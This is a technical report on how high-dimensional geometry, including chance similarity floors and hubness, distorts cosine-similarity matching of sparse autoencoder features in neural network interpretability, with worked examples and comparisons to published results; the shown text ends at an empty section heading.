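# How high-dimensional geometry distorts nearest-feature matching in neural network interpretability

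## How features are matched by cosine similarity

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works by analysing its internal computations. Researchers describe these computations in terms of features, which are patterns inside the network that respond to one recognisable thing, such as text in Arabic script. Current methods find thousands of features. Running a method twice, or on two networks, produces two lists in which the same number doesn't refer to the same feature, so researchers need a criterion for deciding when a feature in one list also exists in the other.

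Researchers usually match features by comparing their directions in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions. For each feature in one list, they find the feature in the other list whose direction is closest, and they count the two as the same feature if the angle between them is small enough. When they choose the best of thousands of candidates in such a space, chance alone raises the best score, and some candidates are chosen far too often because of where they lie. Much of the evidence that different networks learn the same features depends on how large these effects are.

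### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A language model processes text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents each token by a list of *d* numbers, called the activation vector, which can be pictured as a point in *d*-dimensional space. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Anthropic's study *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions in the space, meaning fixed mixtures of the *d* numbers, often make more sense. A widely held hypothesis, called superposition, is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. This works as long as few features are active at once.

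A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It approximates each activation vector *x* as a weighted sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr)$$

The formula on the right is the encoder, which computes how strongly feature *i* is active on *x*. The result is often zero. The sum on the left is the decoder, in which each active feature adds its *decoder direction* $d_i$, a vector of length 1, scaled by its activity. The *F* decoder directions form a *feature dictionary*. Training sets the vectors $w_i$ and $d_i$ and the offsets *b* and $c_i$ by rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalising activity. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the *k* most active features on each input. Bricken and colleagues applied the method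 to a layer of 512 neurons, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and analysed one with 4,096 in detail.

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstruction. Matching mostly uses the decoder vector. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) argues for this choice because encoder vectors may be similar merely because the features face the same pressure to stay inactive, whereas decoder vectors have to represent the features' content. That seems a fair reason to prefer the decoder, but it means the standard comparison leaves out the vector that determines when a feature is active.

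Directions can also come from labelled examples. A *probe direction* tracks one concept chosen beforehand, and comes from a linear classifier or a difference of means. *PERSONA* (2026) uses a difference of means for personality traits such as extraversion. It averages the activations over responses that express the trait, then subtracts the average over responses that suppress it.

### Scoring a match

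*Cosine similarity* is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. Given a direction *a* and a dictionary *B*, the *max-cosine match* of *a* is the feature in *B* with the highest cosine to *a*, and the score of the match is that cosine. Averaging the scores over all the features of a dictionary *A* gives the *mean max cosine similarity*, or MMCS:

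$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F_A}\sum_{i=1}^{F_A} \max_{j}\, \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

MMCS entered SAE research with *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the safety company Conjecture. The company generated artificial activations from random feature directions. Because it knew the true directions, it could use MMCS to measure how well an autoencoder recovered them, regardless of the order in which the autoencoder learned them. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses MMCS this way, taking the true vectors from a model's own sparse neurons.

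The true feature directions in a real language model are unknown, so Conjecture compared two learned dictionaries of different sizes with each other. It reasoned that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so agreement suggests that both are right. Most later use of the score depends on some version of this argument. The argument assumes that wrong dictionaries disagree, but because the score takes the maximum similarity over thousands of candidates, any two dictionaries will always show some agreement.

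Suppose dictionary *A* contains the directions $a_1=(1,0,0)$, $a_2=(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $a_3=(0,0,1)$, and dictionary *B* contains $b_1=(0.8,0.6,0)$, $b_2=(0,0.6,0.8)$ and $b_3=(0.6,0,-0.8)$. All six have length 1, so the cosine similarity between two directions is the sum of the products of their corresponding coordinates. For $a_2$ and $b_1$, this is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
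|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| $a_2$ | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| $a_3$ | 0.00 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

The highest score in each row matches $a_1$ and $a_2$ to $b_1$, and $a_3$ to $b_2$, so MMCS(*A*, *B*) is (0.80 + 0.96 + 0.80)/3, or about 0.85. The highest scores in the columns are 0.96, 0.80 and 0.60, so MMCS(*B*, *A*) is only about 0.79. The two values differ because $b_3$ counts only in the second average. *Group-SAE* (2024), which compares ordinary autoencoders with ones shared between layers, therefore specifies which dictionary it averages over. Other papers average the two values.

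The matching above is *many-to-one* because $b_1$ is matched to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. *One-to-one matching* uses each candidate at most once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds. Here $a_2$ keeps $b_1$, $a_1$ is matched to $b_3$ at 0.60, and the mean falls to 0.79. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found the same effect at full scale. When a feature scored higher under max-cosine matching than under one-to-one matching, its closest candidate was already matched to another feature.

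Many papers also ignore the sign of the cosine. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, average the absolute cosines of one-to-one matches, because flipping both a direction and its coefficient leaves the reconstruction unchanged. By this measure, $b_3$ would match $a_3$ as well as $b_2$ does, although $b_3$ points largely in the opposite direction to $a_3$. The reasoning is sound for dictionaries in general, but the sign matters for an SAE because the encoder described above never produces a negative activity.

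### Seeds, models and probes

*Feature universality* is the claim that different networks or training runs learn the same features. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) uses two language-model architectures to test the broader hypothesis that different networks may converge on similar algorithms for similar tasks. Researchers use matching in three settings, each time to support a different claim.

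The simplest comparison keeps the language model fixed and trains the autoencoder twice from different random starting points, or *seeds*. Both dictionaries then describe the same activations, so their directions can be compared directly. This tests whether the features are reproducible. In an early result, Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features in one large dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared between seeds. Reporting has since become stricter. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the mean max cosine, the share of features whose best match exceeds 0.7, and a count of "shared features". To count as shared, a feature must have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, and both cosines must exceed 0.7.

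A variant of this compares dictionaries of different sizes. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025), a study of models trained on chemical structures, reports under the heading of universality a mean best match of 0.94 in an early layer, with over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features above 0.9. In deeper layers the mean stays near 0.90 but the share above 0.9 drops to between 55% and 65%, so the mean alone hides most of the change.

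When people call features universal, they usually mean that separately trained models learn the same ones, and matching features between such models supports this claim. If they do learn the same features, findings from one model carry over to the next, and the features are unlikely to be artefacts of the method. But separately trained models have no common axes. The seventeenth number in one model's activation vector is unrelated to the seventeenth in the other's, so a cosine between their decoder directions has no obvious interpretation until the two spaces are aligned.

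Bricken and colleagues avoided the problem by matching features on behaviour. They ran two one-layer models on the same text and paired the features whose activations were most correlated. The median correlation between a feature and its best match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for single neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) also pairs features by correlated activation, then compares the geometry of the two sets. Later writers sometimes confuse the two kinds of comparison. A post titled *Features of SAEs are universal* lists *Towards Monosemanticity* among works that report decoder cosines around 0.9, but that paper compared activations. The post's own decoder cosines for nine Pythia-70m models average 0.91 to 0.93. Yet when its author ran one model's autoencoder on another model's activations, the reconstruction at most layers was worse than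 guessing the average activation.

In the remaining setting, a researcher has a probe direction for a concept, such as positive sentiment, and looks for the nearest dictionary feature. A close match supports the claim that the dictionary contains the concept, and perhaps that the feature is suitable for steering the model. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) makes this comparison on Google's Gemma 2 2B and finds that the features most similar to the probe also tend to rank near the top when other methods select features for steering. Because the probe and the dictionary come from the same model, a match is only indirect evidence of universality. It suggests that two methods, one with labels and one without, find the same direction.

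### Level, ranking and meaning

A match can mislead in its level, in its ranking or in its meaning. These are separate failures and they call for separate checks.

The *level* of a score is misleading when it is high by chance. In three dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so the best of three random candidates scores 0.5 on average (the report's own calculation). The 0.80 that $a_1$ obtained above is therefore weaker evidence of a match than it seems. The *chance floor* is the best-match cosine expected when two sets of directions have no real correspondence, and every score needs to be compared with it. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), which compares 162 vision models, makes this correction. Its dimensions contain no negative numbers, so any two of them overlap somewhat even when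 they are unrelated, and the paper rescales its agreement score so that 0 means chance-level agreement.

People can also overestimate the chance floor. This report's estimate is only about 0.12 for the dictionary in *Feature Lottery?* (2026), which has 2,048 features in 768 dimensions. The paper, however, asserts that two large sets of random directions pair up almost perfectly because every direction finds a close partner among so many.

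*Ranking* fails when the wrong candidate comes first. High dimensions make this more likely through two effects. *Distance concentration* is the tendency of distances or cosines between points to become nearly equal as dimension grows. The best candidate then scores only slightly better than the runners-up, so a small disturbance can change which one ranks first. *Hubness* is a skewed distribution of nearest-neighbour counts, in which a few points (hubs) are nearest to many others and many points (antihubs) are nearest to none. A point's count, called its *k-occurrence*, is the number of times it appears among the *k* nearest neighbours of other points. In the toy example, with *k* = 1 and queries from *A*, $b_1$ has a count of two and $b_3$ has a count of zero.

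Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found what looks like a hub in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Eight of 83 probe directions for unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, had the same nearest dictionary feature. Bal leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, weak probe directions or a feature that responds to many things. In each case, being nearest to the law probe is poor evidence that this feature is about law.

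A low score does not prove that the ranking is wrong. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that encoder and decoder matchings can agree on a feature's partner while both cosines remain moderate. The partner may well be right then, even though a threshold of 0.7 would reject the pair.

That leaves *meaning*: the directions really do coincide, well above chance, and the features still do not share a function. A decoder cosine, as Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, explain, compares what two features add to the activations and does not test whether they are active on the same tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the two properties can come apart completely, even in autoencoders that reconstruct perfectly. They measure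 shared activity by a second cosine, taken between the two features' lists of activities over many inputs *x*:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x f_i(x)\, g_j(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_x f_i(x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_x g_j(x)^2}}$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of a feature from one dictionary and $g_j(x)$ is that of a feature from the other. The decoder cosine can be 1 while this quantity is 0, and the reverse is also possible. For example, suppose two features share a direction, but one fires only in news text and the other only in computer code. Their decoder cosine is 1, but this quantity is 0 because they are never active together. The same paper shows that if the rest of the network acts linearly, the similarity of two features' effects on the output equals $r_{ij}$ times a cosine taken after the network has transformed both directions. The effects of features that never fire together therefore have a similarity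 of zero, regardless of how similar the features' directions are.

Bal reports a toy model in which one true feature matched a dictionary feature with an absolute cosine of 0.9997, yet the dictionary feature never fired on 500 inputs that contained the true one. The two vectors pointed in opposite directions because the dictionary feature represented another true feature, almost exactly opposite to the first. A signed cosine would have exposed the bad match, so the example is stronger evidence against dropping the sign than against using cosines. A signed cosine does not help with the news-and-code case, where the signs agree.

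Two dictionaries may also resemble each other because they had similar starting directions. In the 2,048-feature dictionary of *Feature Lottery?*, the cosine between the random starting directions and the fully trained ones was 0.895, far above the chance floor. This is probably because training barely moved the decoder, which is one of the explanations the paper offers. If two autoencoders began from that same start and drifted away from it in unrelated directions, this report calculates that their matched features would still have a cosine of about 0.895², or 0.80. They would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 regardless of what either autoencoder had learned. A common start is therefore worth ruling out when two models have decoder cosines near 0.9 but their activations do not match.

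## Two random dictionaries: how much similarity chance produces

If two dictionaries consist of random directions spread evenly over all *d* dimensions, the chance floor can be calculated exactly with elementary geometry. The directions in learned dictionaries are not spread evenly, so this value doesn't settle any real case by itself. But it gives a baseline for published scores and shows how uneven a dictionary would have to be before chance could explain a cosine of 0.7. Floors and probabilities in this section are the report's own calculations unless the text credits a source.

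### One random pair

The cosine between a fixed direction *a* and a random direction *b* in *d* dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.088 in 128 dimensions, 0.036 in 768 (the width of GPT-2 small) and 0.016 in 4,096. If both vectors have length 1 and we rotate the axes so that *a* lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of *b*. Each value of that coordinate is as likely as its negative, so the mean is 0. The squares of the *d* coordinates of *b* add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/*d*. The standard deviation is the square root of that average.

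The whole distribution is hardly more difficult. The points of the sphere whose first coordinate equals *t* form a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, and the size of these slices gives the density of the cosine:

$$p(t) \;\propto\; (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1$$

In three dimensions the exponent is 0 and every cosine is equally likely, as in the toy example above. In 768 dimensions the exponent is 382.5, so the slices shrink to almost nothing a short distance from *t* = 0. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses an equivalent form of this law, in which *t*² follows a Beta(½, (*d*−1)/2) distribution, and confirms it by sampling in 3, 8 and 768 dimensions.

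Distance concentration is the same fact expressed in distances. Two unit vectors with cosine *t* are $\sqrt{2-2t}$ apart. In three dimensions, the middle 95% of random pairs are between 0.32 and 1.97 apart, which is nearly the whole possible range. In 768 dimensions, they are between 1.36 and 1.46 apart.

### The best of many candidates

For large *d*, the probability that one random cosine exceeds *t* is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that changes slowly with *t*. Among *F* candidates, the expected number above *t* is *F* times that. The best candidate should lie about where this number drops to one:

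$$F\,e^{-dt^2/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}}$$

The estimate is too high, because the factor left out is well below 1. For an exact answer, let $P(t)$ be the true probability that one cosine exceeds *t*. All *F* independent candidates stay below *t* with probability $(1-P(t))^F$, and this gives the full distribution of the best match, including its mean:

| *d* | *F* | $1/\sqrt d$ | $\sqrt{2\ln F/d}$ | Mean best match |
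|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2,048 | 0.088 | 0.345 | 0.299 |
| 512 | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.188 | 0.167 |
| 768 | 16,384 | 0.036 | 0.159 | 0.143 |
| 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.069 |

The last column gives the chance floor. The simple formula overestimates it by 9% to 16%, which is accurate enough to quickly check a paper's numbers but not to decide whether a score just above the floor reflects more than chance.

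These values agree with published measurements. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, generated two random dictionaries of 512 features in 128 dimensions and got a mean cosine of 0.255 after one-to-one matching. The floor for max-cosine matching at that size is 0.266, and one-to-one matching should give a slightly lower value, as it did in the toy example.

With 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions, a single best match varies by about 0.01 around its mean of 0.143. MMCS averages thousands of such matches, so it varies by far less than 0.001. An MMCS of 0.15 would therefore be overwhelming evidence against pure chance, but practically worthless as evidence of shared features. A researcher who matches a single probe direction has no average to rely on and must allow for the full variation of about 0.01.

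Distance concentration also narrows the gap between the best candidate and the next. In the 768-dimensional case, this gap averages less than 0.01. Rotating the query direction by 8 degrees typically changes the difference between two candidates by about 0.007, which is close to the size of the gap, so a small rotation can change which candidate ranks first. This is a problem only when the best candidate's similarity is near the chance floor. A candidate at 0.7 leads the unrelated ones by more than 0.5 and will still rank above them after any small rotation.

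### The floor in early SAE results

Chance similarity appeared as an unexplained peak in early SAE research. Researchers following up Conjecture's report trained autoencoders on a 128-unit layer of a small transformer and compared a dictionary of 1,024 features with one of 8,192. The best-match scores fell into two groups, one near 1 and one near 0.3. The researchers speculated that the upper group contained the real features, since these recurred in the larger dictionary, and that the lower group was dead features or noise.

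With 8,192 candidates in 128 dimensions, the floor is 0.33 and the most likely single value is about 0.32, so the lower peak lies almost exactly where chance alone would produce it. A follow-up analysis tested this by replacing both dictionaries with random vectors. Below a cutoff of 0.5, the random scores had nearly the same distribution as the real ones. A feature that scored 0.3 had no counterpart in the other dictionary, so its score should not be read as 30% similarity. The analysis did not rule out that some low-scoring features were meaningful ones the larger dictionary had missed, rather than dead features or noise.

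The two peaks also show how an average can mislead. Fewer than a quarter of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary from the same experiments belonged to the upper group. If a quarter score 1 and the rest score 0.33, MMCS is 0.50. Someone who doesn't know the floor would probably read that as half the features matching. A rescaling like the one in the study of 162 vision models, which puts chance at 0, corrects for this:

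$$\frac{\mathrm{MMCS} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here this gives 0.25, the right share. We can read it as a share only because the scores split into two groups. The average could be the same if every feature matched moderately well, and a histogram of the scores would distinguish the two cases where MMCS can't.

### Scores measured against the floor

In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived the expected MMCS of random dictionaries from order statistics, the theory of the largest of many random draws. The predictions came within 0.03% of the measured values in dimensions from 128 to 1,024. Liu then trained autoencoders from different seeds and tracked over time how well each one reconstructed the activations and how far the MMCS between seeds rose above its random value.

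The main test case was a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with *d* = 128. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when decoders from different seeds were still no more alike than random dictionaries. MMCS then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. This implies a random value of 0.299, which matches the table above for 2,048 features in 128 dimensions.

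Liu also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, at widths from 512 to 1,024. In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, agreement between seeds reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level for dictionaries ranging in size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the data actually occupy. With less training, dictionaries had seemed to become unstable above a certain ratio of size to effective rank, but this threshold disappeared once every autoencoder had trained long enough.

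Pythia-410M has the larger multiple but the lower cosine. It has 1,024 dimensions, so its effective rank is at most 1,024 and the largest of these dictionaries had at most 10,240 features. The floor for that size is 0.12, so 4.7 times the floor is below 0.6, compared with 0.73 in the arithmetic model. A multiple of the floor measures how surprising a score would be under chance, and the floor shrinks as dimension grows. In 128 dimensions with 2,048 features, two identical dictionaries would score only 3.3 times random. The rescaled score is better for comparing agreement across models. It is about 0.61 for the arithmetic model and no more than about 0.5 for Pythia-410M.

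One of Liu's results shows that a score can easily beat the random floor and still be misleading. Autoencoder training often leaves some features "dead" (they never fire), and a common remedy is to restart them with new directions. When Liu did this, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below its level in training without restarts. Liu calls the jump a phantom and attributes it to the training dynamics. A plausible mechanism is that both runs reset their dead features towards the same badly reconstructed inputs, which would make the decoders alike before either had learned much. Whatever the mechanism, the score exceeds the random floor as clearly as a real match does. Comparison with random dictionaries can rule out coincidence, but not similarity produced by a shared training procedure.

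*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports the same order of events. In low-compute runs on a stored set of activations, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random value. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when the features fired and what they did lagged behind. The study's title and method are so similar to Liu's that I would not count the two as independent confirmations.

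*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found similar evidence in a much larger model, Gemma 2 2B. It trained autoencoders on reduced amounts of data from the model and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2% of features matched it under a strict criterion. At 50 million, 29% matched. The paper's theory helps explain why feature matching lags behind reconstruction. More data makes two runs agree on their features only if a single dictionary is the best solution and training finds it. Good reconstruction requires neither, because many different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations.

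### A null has to copy the matching procedure

A random baseline is only useful if it goes through the same selection as the real score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 between matched features from different seeds, against 0.034 for a random baseline. The paper chose the candidates with the most similar decoders as its real matches but drew the baseline candidates at random. The baseline therefore leaves out the similarity that choosing the closest candidate would produce by chance. The gap is wide enough that the conclusion probably holds, but the baseline makes it look better supported than it is.

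Small differences in procedure matter more when the real score is low. Patil and colleagues trained autoencoders on networks that solve physics equations, again with 512 features in 128 dimensions. The one-to-one cosine between seeds was 0.265 to 0.270, slightly above the 0.255 for their random dictionaries. If they had used the max-cosine floor of 0.266, the learned dictionaries would have looked random.

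Patil and colleagues nonetheless argue that the features are reproducible, because each one has a counterpart in the other seed whose activity over the inputs correlates with its own at 0.81 to 0.86. This correlation is also the best of 512 candidates, and the paper doesn't report what value chance would produce. That value could be high, because the networks' activations have an effective rank of only 2.7 to 5.5 out of 128. In five dimensions, 512 random directions would give a mean best cosine of about 0.96. That figure doesn't transfer directly to correlations between activity patterns, but a correlation of 0.8 is much weaker evidence of reproducibility in a space this small than in one with hundreds of dimensions.

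### What raises the floor

The number of candidates has little effect on the floor because the floor grows only with the square root of that number's logarithm. In 768 dimensions, going from 16,384 features to 131,072 raises the floor from 0.143 to 0.159. Ignoring the sign of the cosine raises it by about 0.006, the same as doubling the size of the dictionary.

Wang's study shows how slowly the floor rises even at an extreme scale. It measures how strongly the components of a transformer are connected, by comparing the direction in which one component writes with the direction that another reads. In GPT-2 small this gives 622,854,144 pairs of neurons in 768 dimensions. Writing *N* for the number of pairs, Wang finds the median of the largest absolute cosine by solving

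$$N \cdot P(|\cos| > t) = \ln 2$$

The largest similarity that chance produces among the more than half a billion pairs is only about 0.217, and in 95% of random draws it would stay below 0.231.

The trained neurons follow the chance law closely for most pairs and depart from it completely in the tail:

| Absolute cosine above | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 18,000 | 511,605 |
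| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.50 | 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 2,066 |

On ordinary text, the pairs above 0.5 are active together much more than random pairs, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.03. This is independent evidence that the pairs are related, because they were selected by geometry alone, without using any text.

Dimension has a far stronger effect than dictionary size, and what counts is the number of dimensions that the directions really use. Suppose that the features vary by different amounts along different axes, with variance $\lambda_i$ along axis *i*. The typical cosine between two unrelated features then has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

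$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_i \lambda_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This is one common definition of effective dimension. (Patil and colleagues use another, based on entropy.) It equals *d* when all the variances are equal and falls towards 1 as a single axis takes over. For 16,384 candidates, the floor changes as follows:

| Effective dimension | Mean best match |
|---|---|
| 768 | 0.14 |
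| 192 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.53 |
| 25 | 0.70 |

In the 50-dimensional row, the standard deviation of a single cosine is $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.141. The simple formula gives $\sqrt{2 \times 9.70/50} = 0.62$, while the exact law gives 0.53. So if a model has thousands of dimensions but its features lie in only 50 of them, unrelated dictionaries will have an MMCS above 0.5. The table slightly understates chance similarity for uneven dictionaries, because features along the most crowded axes have closer matches than the average feature. A mean direction shared by all the features would raise chance similarity further.

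### Can chance explain a cosine of 0.7?

For random directions spread evenly in 512 dimensions, the usual threshold of 0.7, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also adopts from earlier work, is almost 16 standard deviations above zero. The exact probability that one random pair exceeds it is about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁷. Two dictionaries of 8,192 features form 67 million pairs, but the expected number of random pairs above the threshold is only about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁹, so chance would almost never produce even one match.

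Everything then depends on how uneven real dictionaries are, and there is good evidence that they are uneven. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, start from a limit on how far apart directions can be. When *F* unit vectors share *d* < *F* dimensions, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least

$$\frac{F-d}{d\,(F-1)}$$

For a large dictionary this is close to 1/*d*, the value for random directions. Random directions are therefore spread about as widely as possible on average, so a learned dictionary cannot be spread much more widely.

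The paper refines this by measuring how much interference remains when the best linear method reads each feature out of the dictionary, then dividing the result by the theoretical minimum. The ratio is 1 when every feature is equally easy to separate from the others. Random dictionaries scored between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 released matrices, 24 of them SAE decoders, and all scored higher than random ones of the same shape, between 1.0055 and 1.2018. To find the cause, the researchers trained autoencoders on a copy of a model with random weights. In all 10 layers they compared, the ratio fell to between 1.0038 and 1.0065. The unevenness therefore comes mostly from what the language model has learned, and fitting an autoencoder adds little.

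This is convincing evidence that learned dictionaries are not random, but the ratio can't be used to calculate how much similarity chance alone would produce. Stretching the whole set of vectors along one axis leaves the ratio unchanged, even though it would lower the effective dimension and raise every best-match score.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) calculated the variance of SAE decoder directions for Gemma 2 2B along each principal axis, from the widest to the narrowest. The variances fell off as a power law, most steeply in the middle of the network, whereas evenly spread directions should have nearly equal variances. At layer 12 the slope over the 100 widest axes was −0.47, compared with about −0.25 in the first and last layers studied. The variance of the model's raw activations declined much more slowly.

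A slope of −0.47 raises the floor only a little. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, and if the variance along axis *i* falls as $i^{-0.47}$ across all of them, the effective dimension is still about 1,200. For 16,384 features, that raises the floor from 0.08 to 0.11. The slope might be steeper beyond the first 100 axes. In the worst case, where the dictionary has no variance outside those axes, the effective dimension would be about 70 and the floor roughly 0.45, which is still well below 0.7.

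Wang ran into a related problem when comparing trained components with an even-spread null. In GPT-2 small, 47% of pairs of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) were connected at least two standard deviations more strongly than chance, and all of them would have counted as discoveries. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind in the same trained model and kept only those that stood out. SAE matching could use the same idea. A match at 0.5 in 768 dimensions is too strong to be a coincidence between random directions, but it may be ordinary for two features that both concern computer code.

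An effective dimension describes the whole dictionary, but features can still be crowded in one region. Li and colleagues found that features which fire in the same documents point in similar directions far more than they would under random geometry, and that mathematics and code features form a region of their own. A feature inside such a cluster has many close neighbours. Its best match in another dictionary could therefore score well above the global floor and still be only a neighbour of its true counterpart, which the other dictionary may not contain.

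## Why a few points become everyone's nearest neighbour

When random directions are spread evenly, every candidate in a dictionary is equally likely to be the best match. Real data are rarely spread evenly, and a few points then become the nearest neighbour of far more than their share of the others. Researchers in music retrieval, speech recognition and fingerprint identification found such points before anyone had explained them well. *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) gave the explanation that most later work starts from. As in the previous section, numbers without a cited source are this report's own calculations.

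### Counting neighbours

A point's k-occurrence, written $N_k$, is the number of nearest-neighbour lists it appears in. A set of *n* points produces *n* lists with *k* places each, so the average count is *k* for any data. Every extra place that a hub takes is one that other points lose, which is why antihubs accompany hubs. Since the average can't vary, Radovanović and colleagues measure hubness by the skewness of the counts:

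$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\bigl[(N_k - \mu)^3\bigr]}{\sigma^3}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the counts. The value is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few points have very high counts.

Their first experiment used 10,000 random points with *k* = 5. The coordinates were independent and came either from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or from a normal distribution. The last two columns below give the rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean of the data:

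| Dimensions | Skewness, uniform | Skewness, normal | Correlation, uniform | Correlation, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 1.54 | 2.06 | −0.80 | −0.88 |
| 100 | 5.45 | 19.21 | −0.87 | −0.87 |

If points filled places in the nearest-neighbour lists at random, the skewness of the counts would be about 0.45. In three dimensions there are no hubs, and a point's position has almost no effect on its count. In 100 dimensions the skewness is far above the random value, and the points with high counts lie near the mean.

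These figures are for ordinary (Euclidean) distance. The uniform points also produced hubs under cosine distance, but the normal points did not at any of the three dimensions. The authors expected this exception to be rare in practice. The exception matters here because feature matching also uses cosines.

They then examined 50 real data sets, including gene measurements and text. Skewness rose with the number of dimensions (rank correlation 0.62), and more reliably with the *intrinsic* dimension (0.80), which is roughly the number of dimensions needed to describe the data. To test whether intrinsic dimension was responsible, they shuffled the values within each column. This keeps each column's distribution but removes the dependence between columns, so the data fill all the available dimensions. In one data set with 216 columns, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.49. The highest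 skewness in the collection, 8.8, came from 2,000 film reviews compared by cosine, so using cosine does not always prevent high skewness.

Hubs don't necessarily increase the number of wrong neighbours. Where the data had class labels, the authors counted how often a point and its neighbour belonged to different classes. The share of these mismatches had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08). It depended on how much the classes overlapped within clusters. In high dimensions, though, the mismatches were more concentrated in the hubs. A researcher who inspects a handful of matches at random could therefore estimate the error rate fairly well and still miss one feature that accounts for many of the errors.

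### Why points near the mean become hubs

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, a paper about evaluating image and audio generators, explain the effect with Pythagoras' theorem. Put the origin at the mean of the data. In high dimensions, two independent normal points *x* and *y* lie in nearly perpendicular directions, so

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2 \approx \lVert x\rVert^2 + \lVert y\rVert^2$$

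When we look for the nearest neighbour of *x*, the first term is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends largely on the second term, which doesn't involve *x*. A candidate that is slightly closer to the mean than the rest therefore has an advantage with every query. Removing that candidate doesn't help, because the next most central point takes its place.

Radovanović and colleagues prove a version of this for normal data. They compare two points at fixed positions in the distribution, for example one at the typical distance from the mean and another that is two standard deviations closer. Beyond some dimension, the gap between the two points' average distances to the rest of the data keeps growing as dimensions are added, while the spread of those distances stays roughly constant.

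Real data usually form several clusters, and the hubs lie near the cluster centres. In the 216-column data set, a point's count had a correlation of −0.69 with its distance from the nearest cluster centre, but only −0.11 with its distance from the overall mean.

The same argument explains why cosine similarity is an exception. A normally distributed point is unusually central only because its vector is unusually short, and cosine similarity ignores length. Once all the vectors are scaled to length 1, they spread evenly over a sphere and no point is more central than any other. The decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder already have length 1, so only differences in direction can create hubs among them.

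### The same effect with cosines

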